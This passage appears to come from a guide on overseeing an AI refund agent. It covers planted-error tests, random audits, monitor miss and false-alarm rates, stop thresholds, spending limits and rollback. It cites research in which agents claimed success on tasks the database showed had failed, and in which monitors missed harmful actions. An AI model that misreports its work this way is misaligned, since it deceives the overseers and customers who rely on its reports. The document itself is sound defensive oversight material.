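The planted errors need to vary in kind and size. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had made all seven missed errors by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake, so the shop should also plant refunds with a missing delivery date or photo. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection generally rose as errors became more obvious, so a test with only obvious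 mistakes would overstate the catch rate.

Planting too many errors can distort the result. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that a Claude model reviewing drafts for wrong figures checked more when the researchers truthfully told it that errors were more common. People may do the same, so the shop should plant errors sparingly and not announce how many.

This makes the clerk slow to test. If she catches 80 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If she catches 16 of 20, it could be from 58% to 92%. Five planted errors a month would double the number of wrong refunds she sees, and at that rate reaching 100 would take 20 months. The shop can test software on hundreds of planted errors in an afternoon, using a copy of its systems.

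Mitchell and colleagues suggest that someone who misses a planted error should get a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this testing is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the results to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the test. The shop should tell its clerks that it plants errors, and use the results to adjust their workload before it blames anyone.

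### Audits of refunds that passed

Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. To find others, the shop needs to investigate a random sample of refunds that passed every check. SNAP is a good model. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, re-interview recipients and collect new information. The shop's auditor should likewise phone customers instead of rereading the agent's record.

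The audit should also compare the agent's messages with the payment ledger. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that in 44% to 52% of agents' failures on simulated airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success but the database showed otherwise. Purpose-built detectors found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best model reviewer did, for the same amount of human review.

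Random audits often miss rare errors. If 17 of about 9,560 paid refunds are wrong, a random audit of 300 has a 59% chance of finding none of them. With 36 wrong refunds, the chance is still about a third. Jiang and colleagues therefore also inspect the most suspicious conversations and the borderline ones, which finds more faults for the same effort. The shop can do this too, but it should estimate its error rate only from the random part of the sample.

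### Misses and false alarms

The shop should record misses and false alarms separately, because one can improve at the expense of the other. One version of Keeta's agent had a confirmed fault rate of 1.88%, lower than that of the version Keeta deployed. But it got that rate by handing conversations to a person in the first turn, and it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

The two rates also need different tests. For a system that looks for mistakes in scientific papers, *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured false alarms by having people check every mistake it flagged in a sample of 60 papers, and measured misses by planting 90 mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends also measuring wrong work that passes as a share of all work. In the shop's first table, 2% of proposed refunds are wrong and 8.5% of those pass, so 0.17% of all proposed refunds are wrong and go out.

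### Retesting and stopping

These records go out of date whenever a model, prompt, tool or policy changes. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and raised 4 false alarms on 379 harmless ones. The older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions but raised 76 false alarms. Some of this difference came from the way Yang ran the tests, which is also a reason to retest after changing the set-up.

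A model can also change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an older version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign was the field that records which model answered. The shop should log that field for every call and rerun its planted errors on a schedule as well as after known changes. When the refund policy changes, some of the expected answers in the old test cases become wrong. Keeta's software therefore builds a new set of test cases from the latest policy and freezes it, so every version of the agent is tested on the same cases.

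The shop also needs to decide in advance which results will stop the agent. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support agent whose developers required fewer than 5% of reviewed conversation segments to contain a critical error. That limit is too lenient for payments. Suppose the shop tolerates errors in 0.5% of paid refunds, audits 300 at random each month, and stops the agent if it finds five or more errors. At the tolerated rate, the shop would stop the agent by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 3%, it would stop the agent within a month about 95% of the time.

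A single payment to a stranger should stop the agent immediately, whatever the average. The shop should also trigger the stop on purpose now and then to check that it works. Zhang's agent was supposed to lose its freedom to change strategies if the account fell too far in value, but this never happened during the study, so the study did not test the mechanism.

### When every check has missed

In Zhang's most instructive incidents, the errors passed every check. Four strategies stayed in draft status for days, with their automatic sell orders inactive, while every screen showed them as normal. In another incident, the broker's system reported success without an order number, and the agent's software recorded five trades that never happened. The operator found both problems by hand. Recovery measures limit the damage from such errors until someone notices them.

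Before giving the agent a new tool, the shop should write down how to reverse what the tool does. According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), this means specifying the reverse action, who has the authority to take it, what it costs and how long it remains possible. Restoring a deleted file doesn't undo a disclosure of its contents. *POLAR* (2026) presents software that works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so a person can inspect them before approving the action.

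Some systems save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that it can return to after a failure. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt. This helps with files, but a restored agent may pay the same refund twice. One remedy, described in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), is to record irreversible effects separately so that the software can take them into account when it restarts. The survey lists rollback in only 27 of 435 entries and reports that recovery was never measured. The shop should practise recovering test payments, and record how many it can recover and how long that takes.

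**Staged release.** A new version of the agent should start with a small share of the work. If a faulty update makes 5% of paid refunds wrong, it produces about 500 wrong refunds a month when it handles all requests, but 25 when it handles 5% of them. An audit of 100 of the new version's refunds would almost certainly find at least one error. Keeta splits customers between its new version and GPT-5.4 and compares satisfaction ratings. A person must approve the new version before it replaces the previous one, which Keeta keeps as a fallback. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) can also switch off individual features and saves past conversations for retesting.

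**Spending limits.** A limit on each payment doesn't stop an agent from making the same moderate mistake hundreds of times, so the shop also needs a daily limit. Suppose the agent normally pays 325 refunds of $40 a day without approval, or $13,000, and the shop sets the daily limit at $20,000. If a fault multiplies every refund by ten and the check on amounts fails too, the program stops paying after 50 refunds of $400. The shop has then overpaid by $18,000 instead of $117,000.

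Such a limit shouldn't block actions that reduce the damage. Zhang's software limits the value of every order except those that close an options position, because closing a position reduces the risk. Similarly, once the refund agent has reached its daily limit, the program should still let it cancel a refund that hasn't gone out.
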